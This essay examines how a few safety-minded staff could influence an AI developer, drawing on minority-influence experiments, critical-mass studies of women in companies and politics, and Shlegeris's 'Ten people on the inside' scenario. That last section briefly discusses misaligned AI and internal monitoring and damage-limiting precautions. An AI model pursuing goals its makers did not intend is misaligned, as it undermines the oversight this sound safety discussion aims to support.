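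The evidence for these two conditions is weaker than the evidence for consistency. The slide experiments did not vary what the confederates stood to gain or lose, and Moscovici based his studies of dissidents on literary sources and political analyses. Marková adds that style was only one reason for the dissidents' success. Stalin's government had severely punished any protest, whereas the government Sakharov faced treated dissidents harshly but let them exist.

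Refusing to compromise can also backfire. Gabriel Mugny, a social psychologist who studied minorities campaigning on issues such as ecology and military service, gave people texts that made the same case in different tones. The rigid text was "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while the flexible one was "rather" in favour on some. The flexible text usually won more open agreement, and in a few studies a rigid minority that seemed dogmatic moved people further from its position. Mugny concluded that a minority should be firm with those in power but flexible with everyone else. For safety-minded staff, that would mean holding firm with management but compromising with fellow engineers.

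### Dissent that helps even when it is wrong

Nemeth argued that Moscovici had described the benefit of dissent too narrowly. In her view, people who hear a minority disagree think more widely about the whole problem, not just about the minority's position. A majority puts them under stress, which narrows their attention to the majority's answer, but a minority causes less stress and leaves them free to consider other answers.

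She and Joel Wachtler tested this in 1983 with a puzzle. Participants saw a figure and had to say which of six drawings contained it. Three drawings did, but only one was easy to spot. Confederates picked the easy drawing and one of the difficult ones, and their difficult choice was right in some groups and wrong in others. When four of the six people in a group were confederates, the participants tended to copy both answers. When only two were, the participants more often found correct drawings that nobody had mentioned, whether the confederates' difficult choice was right or wrong.

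A safety-minded minority could therefore improve a team's work even if its particular fear was mistaken, because colleagues who looked into it might find a different flaw. But wider thinking doesn't necessarily favour caution, since the same colleagues might find a faster way to train the model.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on whether appointing someone to disagree can substitute for real dissent. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others, like her, favoured a low award. In some conditions, a third person argued for a high one. The participant believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participant's thinking had to come from her belief about the dissenter's sincerity.

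Dissent was more effective when it was sincere. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers report that a devil's advocate in an earlier study mainly led people to shore up the opinion they already held. In a new experiment, they counted and graded the solutions people produced, and the sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate. Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist article *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. If this carries over to companies, a developer with few safety-minded people cannot make up for the shortage by assigning staff to argue against each release.

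### How well the findings hold up

In 1994 Wendy Wood and several co-authors combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises the findings. People who heard a minority's message moved a small to moderate distance towards its position, compared with people who heard no message. They moved about as far when they answered privately as when they answered in front of the minority, which fits poorly with conversion theory's prediction of more change in private.

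Minorities changed people's answers more on indirect questions than on direct ones. If a minority argues that companies are mainly to blame for pollution, a direct question would be whether companies are to blame, while an indirect one might be whether individuals are. People were less aware that their answers to indirect questions put them on the minority's side. Wood and colleagues infer that people do not want to agree with a deviant group even in their own minds. An anonymous poll on whether to delay a release could therefore miss some of a minority's influence, which might appear only in answers about something related, such as outside audits.

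In the 97 experiments, majorities had more influence than minorities on answers to direct questions, whether public or private, and the two had equal influence on answers to indirect ones. Moscovici was right that minorities have more influence than people admit, but wrong that majorities produce only outward agreement.

Moscovici's most striking claim, that a minority can change what people see, has held up least well. Anyone who stares at a blue slide and then at a white screen sees a yellow-orange afterimage, and a green slide leaves a red-purple one. Moscovici and Personnaz told 18 women that a small minority of earlier participants had seen a blue slide as green, and told another 18 that a large majority had. In both groups, a confederate called the slide green every time. The women in the minority group reported afterimages that shifted towards red-purple, although nearly all of them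 kept calling the slide blue. The groups were small, and Moscovici and Personnaz themselves called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

Two replications appeared in the same issue of the journal. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift with majorities as well as minorities, and Sorrentino, King and Leo found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin later noticed that the original slide let through a lot of green light. When he used a purer blue, the afterimages moved in the opposite direction. Butera and colleagues take these results to mean that an odd answer from anyone makes people look at the slide more carefully and so see more of the colour actually in it.

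Studies of opinions have given more support to the idea that minorities can change minds, though the results are mixed. In several experiments by Robin Martin and Miles Hewstone, people won over by a minority were harder to talk out of their new view, held it for longer and were more likely to act on it than people won over by a majority. In Diane Mackie's 1987 research, by contrast, participants thought more about the majority's arguments, and the resulting change in their views was still there a week later.

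Martin and Hewstone traced the conflict to whether the proposal threatened the listener's interests. People thought harder about a minority's case for legalising voluntary euthanasia, which did not threaten their interests, but they thought harder about a majority's case when the proposal was a single European currency, which they expected to hurt them. Safety-minded staff may therefore struggle to get a hearing at all when they argue for delaying a release, because the delay may lose their colleagues money, prestige or both.

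It also matters whether people regard the minority as part of their own group. In experiments by David and Turner, participants changed their opinions after a delay when the minority came from their own side, but rejected the same kind of message from outsiders both at once and later. Other researchers have found the opposite. Pupils at a Spanish girls' school, for example, were more open to an outside minority that favoured legal abortion than to one from their own group. Butera and colleagues suggest that insiders persuade better unless agreeing with them would threaten how people see themselves. Agreeing with an outsider on a sensitive subject is less of a threat, because nobody will mistake the listener for a member of the outsider's group.

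Dislike of the minority can even cost it supporters. In the second of two experiments, Wood and colleagues told students that a minority group shared their opinion. Students who defined themselves partly by not belonging to that group moved away from the opinion. An outside movement that engineers dislike could therefore turn some of them against caution by endorsing it. The 1994 meta-analysis is consistent with this. Members of unusual social groups got less agreement on direct questions than on indirect ones, while minorities that participants knew only as a percentage of the population got as much on both.

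A minority that succeeds may get no credit for it. Psychologists call it social cryptomnesia when a majority adopts an idea and forgets where it came from. In one study by Vernet and colleagues, women viewed women's rights far more favourably than they viewed the feminist groups that had campaigned for those rights. Asking engineers who persuaded them would therefore tend to understate a minority's influence.

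### When people already agree

Moscovici and Personnaz ended with a problem that conversion theory does not solve, which is what makes people act on their new opinion in public after a minority has changed their minds in private. The same problem arises when people held the opinion all along.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that most others do not. It often results from what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) argues that this can keep an unpopular arrangement in place for years and then let it collapse with little warning. Everyone who hides an opinion makes it look rarer, which gives others more reason to hide it. Marková cites a Czech dissident, Milan Šimečka, who described this process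 under Communism. The government only needed citizens to pretend in public that they agreed with its programme, and many did so because they saw no alternative.

Suppose 60 of a company's 100 engineers privately want to delay a release. Five say so regardless of what others do. Each of the other 55 will speak up only if she expects at least 30 colleagues to do the same. They have heard only five people object, so they assume few others agree and keep quiet. Then someone holds an anonymous poll and reads the result at a meeting of the whole company. Nobody has changed her mind about the release, but the 55 now know they are in the majority, and soon all 60 are asking for a delay.

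Reading the result aloud matters because it creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the result, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. If each engineer had received the result in a private message, she would know that 60 people wanted a delay but not whether the others knew it too. She might expect them to stay silent, and so stay silent herself. An announcement does not guarantee that anyone will speak, since silence is still the safest choice for an engineer who expects the rest to be silent. But it lets each engineer expect support, which is one reason an open letter with names on it can do more than a survey with the same findings.

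A single dissenter can have a similar effect. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenge frees other people even if the challenger is wrong. The challenger shows them that disagreement is possible, without persuading them of anything. But this cannot explain the blue-slide results. Almost nobody in the control group called the slides green, so participants had no hidden opinion that the confederates could encourage them to voice.

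In a company, an observer who hears only what people say in public could not tell the two processes apart:

| Engineers out of 100 | If the minority persuaded them | If they already agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly in favour of delay | 5, then 60 | 5, then 60 |
| Average guess at how many favour it | 5, then 60 | 5, then 60 |
| Privately in favour of delay | 5, then 60 | 60, then 60 |

Only the last row differs, so the most useful evidence is a measure of private opinion taken before the change, from the same people who are asked again afterwards. Otherwise new hires could look like converts. Staff may lie in a poll if they doubt that it is anonymous. One way round this is a list experiment, in which half the staff see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus "this release should wait". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are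 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 per cent want the release to wait, and no individual has revealed her answer.

A company could also give some randomly chosen staff the arguments for delay and others only the poll result. If those who saw only the poll result began to speak up while their private views stayed the same, they had been concealing agreement. The company would need to check private views even in this group, because people tend to find an idea more convincing when they learn that many others believe it.

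Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an experiment much like this in Saudi Arabia (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020). Most of the young married men they surveyed privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many men like them agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, without offering any new argument about women's work, those men became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

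Employees may hide a wish to speed up as well as a wish to slow down. In a company that prides itself on caution, some of the staff who praise it may privately disagree, and saying so publicly could lead the company to move faster. A cascade of signatures on a letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore weak evidence that anyone was persuaded, since the signers may already have agreed with it. Showing persuasion would require knowing what the signers thought, and what they believed their colleagues thought, before the letter appeared.

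## Whether proportions matter inside organisations: evidence from women in companies and politics

Participants in the experiments on tipping and persuasion had no boss, budget or career at stake. The longest-running research on whether a minority's share changes what a real organisation does is about women in companies and politics. Women are easy to count, their share has risen over a wide range, and some governments have raised it by law, which comes close to an experiment. There is no comparable evidence for safety-minded staff.

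### How 30 per cent became a rule

In the 1970s the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied the sales force of a large American company, where about 20 women worked among some 300 men. In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (Kanter, 1977), she argued that the women's difficulties came from being few. She called members of a small minority tokens and described three effects on them. Everyone notices a token, so her mistakes become public and she is under pressure to perform. The majority exaggerates how different she is and leaves her out of its informal life. Colleagues also fit her into a stereotyped role, such as the mother or the "iron maiden", whatever she is like.

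Kanter distinguished four types of group. A uniform group has only one kind of member. In a skewed group, the minority members, called tokens, make up at most about 15 per cent. In a tilted group, with a ratio of perhaps 65:35, minority members can form alliances and begin to influence the group's culture. In a balanced group, with a ratio between 60:40 and 50:50, a person's success depends less on which kind of member they are.

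Kanter's evidence came from a skewed group, so her account of larger minorities was conjecture. Childs and Krook (2009), in *Analysing Women's Substantive Representation*, point out that her conjectures also have opposing implications, since members of a growing minority may become allies but may also become individuals with less in common. A later test among academics, *Tokens in the Tower*, compared skewed with tilted settings. Its first study found that proportions affected only one of Kanter's three effects, the tendency to see women as more alike than men. Both men and women showed this tendency, more strongly where women were fewest.

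Kanter explained how colleagues treated saleswomen, not whether hiring more of them would change what the company sold. During the 1980s people began to speak of a "critical mass" of women and to use her idea to explain why women in politics had not changed policy more. Dahlerup (1988), in *From a Small to a Large Minority Women in Scandinavian Politics*, examined the resulting claim that women make a difference once they hold about 30 per cent of seats. The Nordic countries were the best place to test it because women there already held between a quarter and a third of seats.

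Dahlerup found no turning point. In a survey of local councils around Oslo, where women held 20 to 30 per cent of the seats, 51 per cent of the women still felt that people gave less weight to women's opinions. Kanter had expected women to leave less often as their share grew. But the few women in Nordic parliaments between the wars had kept their seats for a long time, and by the 1980s Swedish councillors of both sexes were leaving at about the same rate. A few councils had female majorities for a time, but none of these changed politics fundamentally. Dahlerup thought that numbers had some effect on social conventions, such as the tone of debate. Open hostility to women politicians had faded too, but attitudes outside politics had changed in the same years, and she could not separate their effect from that of women's growing numbers.

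Dahlerup's article nevertheless became a standard source for the 30 per cent rule. She traced how this happened in an essay in *Do Women Represent Women?* (Grey, Tremblay and Dahlerup, 2006). A United Nations body endorsed a target of 30 per cent women in decision-making posts in 1990, and 30 per cent later became the most common quota for candidates. An overview of Latin American quotas explained the figure as the level at which people believe a critical mass forms, and cited the Spanish translation of her article. Grey attributes the threshold to Dahlerup in the same collection, while Centola and colleagues cite both Kanter and Dahlerup for it. In McQuater's *Tip the balance*, an article for market researchers, Centola credits Kanter with the idea that a critical mass of women could overturn sexism in companies, although Dahlerup notes that Kanter never wrote of a critical mass. The figure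 therefore rests on much less research than the number of citations suggests.

### Critical acts and critical actors

Dahlerup proposed looking for critical acts instead, meaning acts that considerably improve a minority's position and lead to further changes. Her examples were recruiting other women, introducing quotas and setting up equality agencies. In Norway, women in the Labour Party won quotas for the party's internal bodies in 1981 and for its election lists in 1983. After the 1985 election, women made up 42 per cent of the party's members of parliament.

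A larger minority can carry out such acts more easily because it needs fewer allies to win a vote. If five women on a council of 100 want a measure, they must win over 46 of the other 95 members, or 48 per cent. Thirty women need only 21 of the other 70, or 30 per cent. But each extra vote helps about as much as the last, so there is no tipping point before the minority becomes a majority. This calculation holds only if the women agree and the council decides by voting.

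Childs and Krook shifted attention from acts to the people behind them. These critical actors may be men or women. They hold much the same opinions as their colleagues but have lower thresholds for acting. For example, Christine McCafferty, a Labour member of the British parliament, campaigned for three years to reduce the tax on sanitary products. She put down three motions, which other members could sign like a petition. The share of Labour women who signed rose from 59 to 71 and then 84 per cent, and the share of Labour men from 50 to 55 and then 73 per cent. An adviser to the finance minister, Gordon Brown, then happened to hear her on the radio and spoke to Brown, and the government cut the tax in 2000. Childs and Krook think progress would have been highly unlikely without her.

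The case shows less clearly than they suggest that initiative mattered more than numbers. McCafferty's campaign grew out of discussions among Labour women after the 1997 election, which had doubled the number of women in the House of Commons. The finance ministry had already considered the cut, and the minister who worked out the details supported it.

Critical actors can also face reprisals for what they do. In 1976, 18 of the 36 women Social Democrats in Sweden's parliament introduced a motion for compulsory paternity leave without their party leadership's approval. The party leader, Olof Palme, rebuked them and parliament voted the motion down, though the party adopted much the same policy that autumn. Senior figures later tried and failed to remove two of the women from their seats.

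A weakness of the theory is that researchers usually recognise critical actors only after a change has happened. Childs and Krook acknowledge this, and add that failed attempts are harder to trace. Collections of such cases will therefore contain too many successes, and researchers cannot use the theory to predict who will bring about a change.

Numbers could also matter because a larger group is more likely to include a critical actor. Suppose one safety-minded person in twenty has the initiative and nerve to be one. A group of three would have a 14 per cent chance of including at least one, a group of 30 a 79 per cent chance, and a group of 100 a chance above 99 per cent. The first people added to the group raise this chance the most, whereas on a critical-mass curve the first additions have almost no effect.

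### Boards with one, two or three women

Company boards are a closer parallel to a technology developer, because they can decide strategy and dismiss the chief executive. Researchers have often proposed three women as the critical mass. Konrad, Kramer and Erkut interviewed 50 women directors of American companies and concluded in a 2008 article that a lone woman risks being a token, two are somewhat better off, and the presence of women becomes normal when there are three.

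Torchia, Calabrò and Huse tested this in 2011 with data on 317 Norwegian firms. They compared boards with one woman, two women and at least three, and found more organisational innovation only in firms with at least three. Those boards also did more work on strategy, which accounted for the link. But firms that are more willing to try new things may also appoint more women, and the study cannot rule this out because it compared firms at a single point in time. Three women is also a different threshold from 30 per cent, since three directors are half of a board of six but a quarter of a board of twelve.

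In 2003, Norway passed a law requiring women to hold roughly 40 per cent of the seats on the boards of public limited companies, and their share rose from under a tenth to 40 per cent by 2008. Because the government imposed the increase, researchers could compare the affected companies with similar companies that the law did not cover. Matsa and Miller (2013) found that the affected companies laid off fewer workers, which raised their labour costs and lowered short-term profits. This was a costly change in what companies did, so it resembles a change of direction in a technology more closely than most findings about women in organisations.

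Other findings give less support to the idea that numbers transform a company. Bertrand, Black and colleagues found that the quota brought little benefit to women below board level in the same companies. Ahern and Dittmar reported in 2012 that the quota reduced the companies' market value, but Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn later reanalysed the question and found no reliable effect. Some companies also changed their legal form, which exempted them from the quota and makes comparisons harder. The law moved most boards past every proposed threshold within a few years, so researchers cannot tell from it whether the change came at 20, 30 or 40 per cent. The new directors also gained votes on the body that supervises management, so the quota changed women's position as well as their share of seats.

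### The same share with a different leader

An Indian constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council seats and a third of the posts of council head for women. West Bengal introduced the two parts separately. It began reserving seats in 1993, and women won 36 per cent of the seats. But they became heads of only 196 of 3,324 councils, and observers were disappointed because they regarded the head's post as the only one with effective power. In 1998 the state began to reserve the heads' posts too. Officials chose every third council from lists ordered by an old serial number, which made the choice effectively random.

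In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) compared 54 councils in one district of West Bengal that had to be headed by a woman with 107 that could be headed by a woman or a man. Women headed only 6.5 per cent of the 107. The law reserved a third of the ordinary seats for women in both groups, so women's share of seats was about the same and the main difference was who led the council. Chattopadhyay and Duflo also surveyed 100 hamlets in Rajasthan, a drier and poorer area.

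To find out what men and women wanted, Chattopadhyay and Duflo recorded the requests that villagers had brought to their councils. In West Bengal, drinking water made up 31 per cent of women's requests for public works and 17 per cent of men's. Women there also asked for roads more often than men, partly because road building gave them work. In Rajasthan men asked for roads more often, since they travelled to find jobs. Spending followed the same pattern:

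| Outcome | Head's post reserved for a woman | Post open |
|---|---|---|
| West Bengal: water facilities built or repaired per village | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| West Bengal: villages with roads in good condition | 41% | 23% |
| West Bengal: councils with an informal school | 67% | 82% |
| Rajasthan: water facilities built or repaired per hamlet | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Rajasthan: hamlets with roads in good condition | 90% | 98% |

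The opposite results for roads are the most persuasive evidence. If women had simply been better or worse administrators, roads should have improved or deteriorated in both places. The size of the effects is less certain. In West Bengal, the gap in water facilities could plausibly be anything from one to seventeen per village, and although men's demand for irrigation was much greater than women's, the mostly male heads did not provide significantly more of it.

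The women who led these councils had no obvious personal advantages. They had nearly three years less schooling than the other heads, 89 per cent had never sat on a council before, and 43 per cent said their husbands helped them. A head has one vote and no veto, but is the only member who works full time. Chattopadhyay and Duflo found similar effects when they compared the women only with heads who were also new to the post, or only with others from disadvantaged groups. Women heads also did not respond more to the particular requests in their own villages. They seem to have spent the money differently from male heads because they wanted different things.

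Chattopadhyay and Duflo describe the decision with a simple equation:

policy = α × (what the leader wants) + (1 − α) × (what others press for),

where α is the leader's weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose 0 stands for the policy women most want and 1 for the policy men most want, and the local elite presses for 0.8. With α at 0.5, replacing a leader who wants 0.7 with one who wants 0.2 moves the policy from 0.75 to 0.5. With α at 0.1 it moves only from 0.79 to 0.74.

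Numbers can matter through the second term, if more people press for the same thing. In West Bengal, women had recently made a request or complaint in 20 per cent of villages where the post of council head was reserved for a woman, compared with 11 per cent of other villages, so reserving the post may also have changed the pressure on the head. The experiment shows that position matters when women's share of seats is held constant. Because that share was about a third in every council, the experiment cannot show how much the share matters, or whether a woman head would have achieved as much with no other women on the council.

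The change did not quickly sustain itself either. In the Rajasthan sample, women won only one of the 60 unreserved posts in the second round of elections, although the quota had put many women in office. In West Bengal, Beaman and colleagues reported in 2009 that women became more likely to stand and win in open elections after their council had been reserved twice. This looks more like a critical mass in the strict sense, but it took about ten years, during which a law kept women in office.

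### When a growing minority meets resistance

A larger minority can also provoke its opponents. In *The effects of group proportions on group dynamics*, Tolbert, Andrews and Simons contrast theories of social contact, which predict that relations improve as a minority grows because people on each side get to know one another, with theories of competition, which predict that they worsen because the majority has more to lose.

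Evidence from New Zealand's parliament gives some support to both. Grey studied its debates on child care, equal pay and parental leave from 1970 onwards. After women passed 15 per cent of members in 1984, these subjects received more attention and women took a greater part in the debates. Labour's women, who had reached 15 per cent within their own party, began to speak of a "team spirit". But when women held about 30 per cent of seats in both parliament and the cabinet, politicians, particularly men, expressed more hostility to feminism. Between 2000 and 2005, women members less often claimed to be acting for women.

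Grey attributes this silence to the backlash, though the electoral system had also changed in 1996, bringing in women who spoke for other groups. The prime minister was also a woman by then, so the hostility may have been a reaction more to women's power than to their number. Despite the hostility, the Labour government introduced paid parental leave in 2002. Grey cites a similar finding by Lyn Kathlene that women on committees in American legislatures spoke less when more women were present.

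A minority of one sometimes does better than a minority of two. A Swedish councillor told Dahlerup that she had been more successful as the only woman on her council, because her colleagues treated her as the expert on women's issues and gave her the committees she wanted. She lost this advantage when a second woman joined and disagreed with her on many subjects. Likewise, managers may defer to a single safety specialist but treat several as a faction, especially if the group can delay a release.

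### How far the comparison with safety holds

Safety-minded engineers can hide what makes them different, which Kanter's tokens could not do. They may therefore escape the extra scrutiny, but hiding also makes it harder to find allies. The share of safety-minded staff in a company could pass 30 per cent without anyone noticing. Dahlerup says that a token's lower status outside the organisation also matters, and notes that men often do well in nursing although they are few. Many safety-minded staff are well-paid researchers whom rival companies would like to hire, so being few may harm them less than it harmed Kanter's saleswomen.

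People can also adopt or drop a concern for safety. The share of women on a board rises only when women join or men leave, but the share of safety-minded staff can rise through persuasion alone. It can also fall without anyone leaving, for instance when a worried researcher is promoted, becomes responsible for revenue and stops prioritising safety. The tipping models describe people who switch sides, so in this respect they fit safety-minded staff better than they fit women on boards.

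Research on women's influence also uses sex as a stand-in for what people want. Sex predicted requests for water quite well in West Bengal, but women in parliaments belong to different parties and often disagree. A weak link between the number of women and policy therefore doesn't prove that the number of people with a shared aim has no effect. Safety-minded people share an aim, but job title is only a stand-in for being safety-minded.

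The evidence on leadership positions transfers better, since it does not depend on how visible a minority is or how others treat it. A developer whose chief executive or head of research becomes safety-minded may change more than one that hires fifty more safety-minded engineers. But a village council head could provide more wells without losing her village to a rival council, whereas a developer that delays a release may lose customers. In Chattopadhyay and Duflo's equation, competition lowers α, the weight on the leader's own preferences, and adds to the pressure for speed, so even a safety-minded leader may change the company less than a new head changed her council.

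## What a few safety-minded staff can do inside a developer

The council heads in West Bengal could redirect spending because they held the most powerful post. Most safety-minded staff at a frontier developer have neither a post like that nor enough allies to form a critical mass. They may still be able to change the company by getting the attention of people who do have power, or by making changes that take so little money or effort that nobody bothers to stop them.

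### Winning a hearing

Senior managers cannot attend to every problem, so what a company does depends partly on which problems reach them. The researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford use the term "issue selling" for attempts by people lower down to direct senior managers' attention. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes a study they published with two colleagues in 2001, in which 42 mid-level managers at a non-profit hospital gave 82 accounts of their own attempts. The accounts suggested that it mattered how the managers presented the issue, whom they involved and when they raised it.

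At the company with the optional two-week safety test, an engineer who wants to make the test compulsory could present it as a way to avoid expensive recalls, win over the release manager first, and wait to raise it until a faulty release has embarrassed the company. She may achieve more alone than ten engineers who make the same request the week before a big launch.

The hospital managers were describing what they believed worked, and they may have been wrong. A manager whose proposal succeeded may credit her timing when the director had already decided to support it. Much also depends on the listener. When Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, asked middle managers what made a good setting for raising an issue, the managers most often named senior managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture. Issue selling may therefore work least well in companies whose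 leaders are unwilling to listen, which is where safety-minded staff most need it.

People who try to change an organisation from within also have to keep their place in it. In *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully studied "tempered radicals", people committed both to their organisation and to a cause or community that may be at odds with its culture. An example would be an engineer who wants her company to succeed but thinks it is moving too fast.

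CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism* describes a Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company who thought its advertisements demeaned Caribbean women. She first tried out her complaint on trusted colleagues in another department, then took it to the advertising group. The company quickly withdrew several campaigns, and the group recruited a woman of colour. The paper also describes a senior manager at a medical equipment company, the only woman at her level, whose male colleagues shouted over one another in meetings. When they interrupted her, she told them that she would not waste her time there unless people listened. The company's president promised to run better meetings. Many of the men admitted that they hated the shouting too, so she had voiced what others already thought, like the lone dissenter in Nemeth's account.

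Both changes cost the companies little, and writers illustrating a strategy tend to choose its successes. The strategy also makes timing difficult. CGO Insights mentions a woman who wanted her employer to provide child care. If she campaigned at once, she might lose a promotion, but if she waited until she was senior, she might wait too long. While they wait, women who learn to be insiders may also become less likely to use their position for wider reforms, and some tempered radicals resolve the strain by leaving or by coming to think like everyone else.

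### Questions in the laboratory

Stories about successful insiders cannot show how often such people succeed. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University collected more systematic evidence by placing social scientists in laboratories and recording what happened to research decisions. He had developed the method in an earlier 33-month study. His larger project ran 30 studies in 13 countries, and each placement was meant to last 12 weeks. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields.

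A social scientist and a researcher regularly discuss a decision the researcher must soon make. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes the four parts of the conversation: the decision, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcome of each. The social scientist only asks questions and tries not to suggest values or answers. Researchers may notice assumptions they hadn't known were guiding them, and may then deliberately do something differently.

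In 93 per cent of the 30 studies, Fisher reports, researchers came to see their work differently. In 83 per cent they deliberated more about values, and in 66 per cent they made practical changes to procedures or to the direction of their research. The social scientists were free to depart from the method, which allows a comparison:

| Use of the structured questions | Studies | Studies with practical changes |
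|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The second row follows from Fisher's percentages. The pattern suggests that an outsider achieves little just by being present, and more by regularly asking about real decisions. But Fisher was assessing his own method. The social scientists also chose how to work, so the questions may have caught on in laboratories that were already open to change.

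The examples in his report also concern efficiency rather than safety. One laboratory found a new approach to an experiment that had failed, and another shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. These examples do not show that a few questions can persuade researchers to give something up for safety. Researchers who think harder about their work may simply get faster at it.

The later study by Yaddanapudi and colleagues followed four early-career scientists on a German COVID-19 project, after a fifth dropped out for lack of time. At the start, one scientist associated the social side of the work with laboratory security and keeping friends and family interested. Twelve weeks later, the same scientist talked about research that would benefit society and counted people in public spaces among its stakeholders. The study also recorded some changes in behaviour. With four participants and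 no comparison group, it shows how a change of outlook can develop, but not how often the conversations cause one.

Safety staff at a developer would find it hard to copy this neutral role, since everyone knows what they want. They could still borrow the format by asking a colleague what else she might do about next week's release, which takes less of her time than a new approval process and leaves the decision with her.

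### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered how much a handful of staff could do under bad conditions. Shlegeris imagined a developer in a great hurry, whose leaders occasionally talk about the risks of AI but do not take seriously the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Ten employees do take it seriously. They have little political capital, but the company lets people act on their own initiative. Their jobs are safe as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than dismissing them.

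Anything they do must therefore take few resources and not get in their colleagues' way, because the company will drop any measure that makes their work harder. The ten can run something complicated within their own team, but anything that affects other people's work has to be very simple. Suitable measures might include monitoring how the company uses its own models and limiting the damage a misbehaving model could do. The ten could also collect evidence of danger, which might persuade the company to allow more measures, or do research aimed at making future models trustworthy.

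Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, and that "ten is much better than zero". He reasons that a careless company with nobody assigned to the problem would skip even easy precautions. Many more people worry about catastrophic risk outside such a company than inside it, and they could develop methods that the ten can install with little effort. If the careless company led the field, more cautious rivals could concentrate on safety research that the leader could adopt. If several careless companies were equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and let others do research for general use.

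The scenario is a thought experiment, and he doesn't estimate how much the risk would fall. But it implies a curve that, unlike the critical-mass curve, rises steeply from the first person and then flattens. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, someone who has talked to many former employees of AI companies usually advises against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, but thinks an extra person adds much less at Anthropic, where many others would already try to put reasonable precautions in place.

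The commenters disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. They would make up 1 per cent of about 1,000 researchers, so they might expect 1 per cent of the computing power. Another commenter argued that the ten could often justify a project on several grounds. For example, monitoring the company's own use of AI might interest managers who don't care about misalignment. Shlegeris then imagined 3 per cent. A critic with experience at Google replied that 0.3 per cent was more realistic, because the ten would need less computing power than the teams building new models and their work would be worth less to the company.

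The tenfold gap between these estimates matters less than it seems, because the critic also thinks that safety researchers can do useful work with 0.3 per cent. The more serious objection is that almost every useful measure affects other employees' work. A large company's systems are complicated, and even finding out how another team uses a model means interrupting somebody. The critic allowed that the ten staff could probably check records of the company's AI use afterwards, especially if they combined this with analysis the company already wanted. A defender of the scenario answered that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mainly work on AI that the company uses internally. A survey asking engineers at several developers which precautions they would tolerate could narrow this disagreement.

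The critic doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much, and the defender agreed that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. If one safety-minded person in twenty could be a critical actor, as in the earlier example, ten random recruits have only a 40 per cent chance of including at least one.

The company could also make even safety measures that demand little of it impossible. Other commenters on *Ten people on the inside* suggested that it might keep information from passing between teams, or decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. If AI automates enough of the research, a tiny trusted group could build the most powerful systems without the ten knowing. This would undermine influence from below more generally, because most employees would no longer be involved in the work they hope to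 change.

### Whether to join

Someone worried about AI might conclude that they should become one of a developer's few safety-minded staff. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, lists jobs at frontier developers and holds that working at one can be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. It made this case in reply to *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, in which Remmelt Ellen expects even safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to do more harm than good.

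The strongest argument for joining a developer is access. Insiders can study models before release, with more computing power and better information than they would have elsewhere, and only they can install precautions in the company's own systems. But a company may forbid its safety staff to publish evidence of danger, and may not tell them about all of its research. A commenter in the discussion of Ellen's essay therefore thinks that a worried person may do more good in a team that builds the models, where they would see more of the company's work.

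The same commenter expects insiders to influence their colleagues, because beliefs within an organisation tend to converge. A persuasive person who takes the risk seriously will make others take it more seriously. An engineer on the product side may also seem more impartial than a safety researcher, who is paid to worry about risk. But the organisation can also change the insider's views. Ellen argues that long hours among people on the same high pay make it hard to keep perspective, and that the pay itself makes it hard to leave. Finding out which influence is stronger would require surveying the same employees before they joined and again some years later.

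Supporters of joining also say that if a safety-minded person turns a job down, the company will hire someone who cares less. This is plausible for a job on a safety team, but it is a weaker defence of taking a job that speeds up AI, because a company that offers someone a job usually expects them to do it better than the next candidate. If skilled people are scarce, each one who joins also adds to the total work that gets done. Ellen accepts that less able people might fill the jobs and says he would prefer that.

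A good example supports his claim that safety research helps companies sell products. In 2017 a team that included safety researchers at OpenAI published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers later used the method to turn language models into popular chatbots. One can reply that companies would have found some way to make their models behave, because customers demanded it. If so, the researchers sped up the industry less than Ellen fears, but they also deserve less credit for making the models safer.

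Precautions survive in a careless company if they cost little, and they are more likely to survive if they also help the business. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* therefore recommends measures that improve the main product. So the ten staff in that scenario might keep their jobs longest by doing the work Ellen most objects to.

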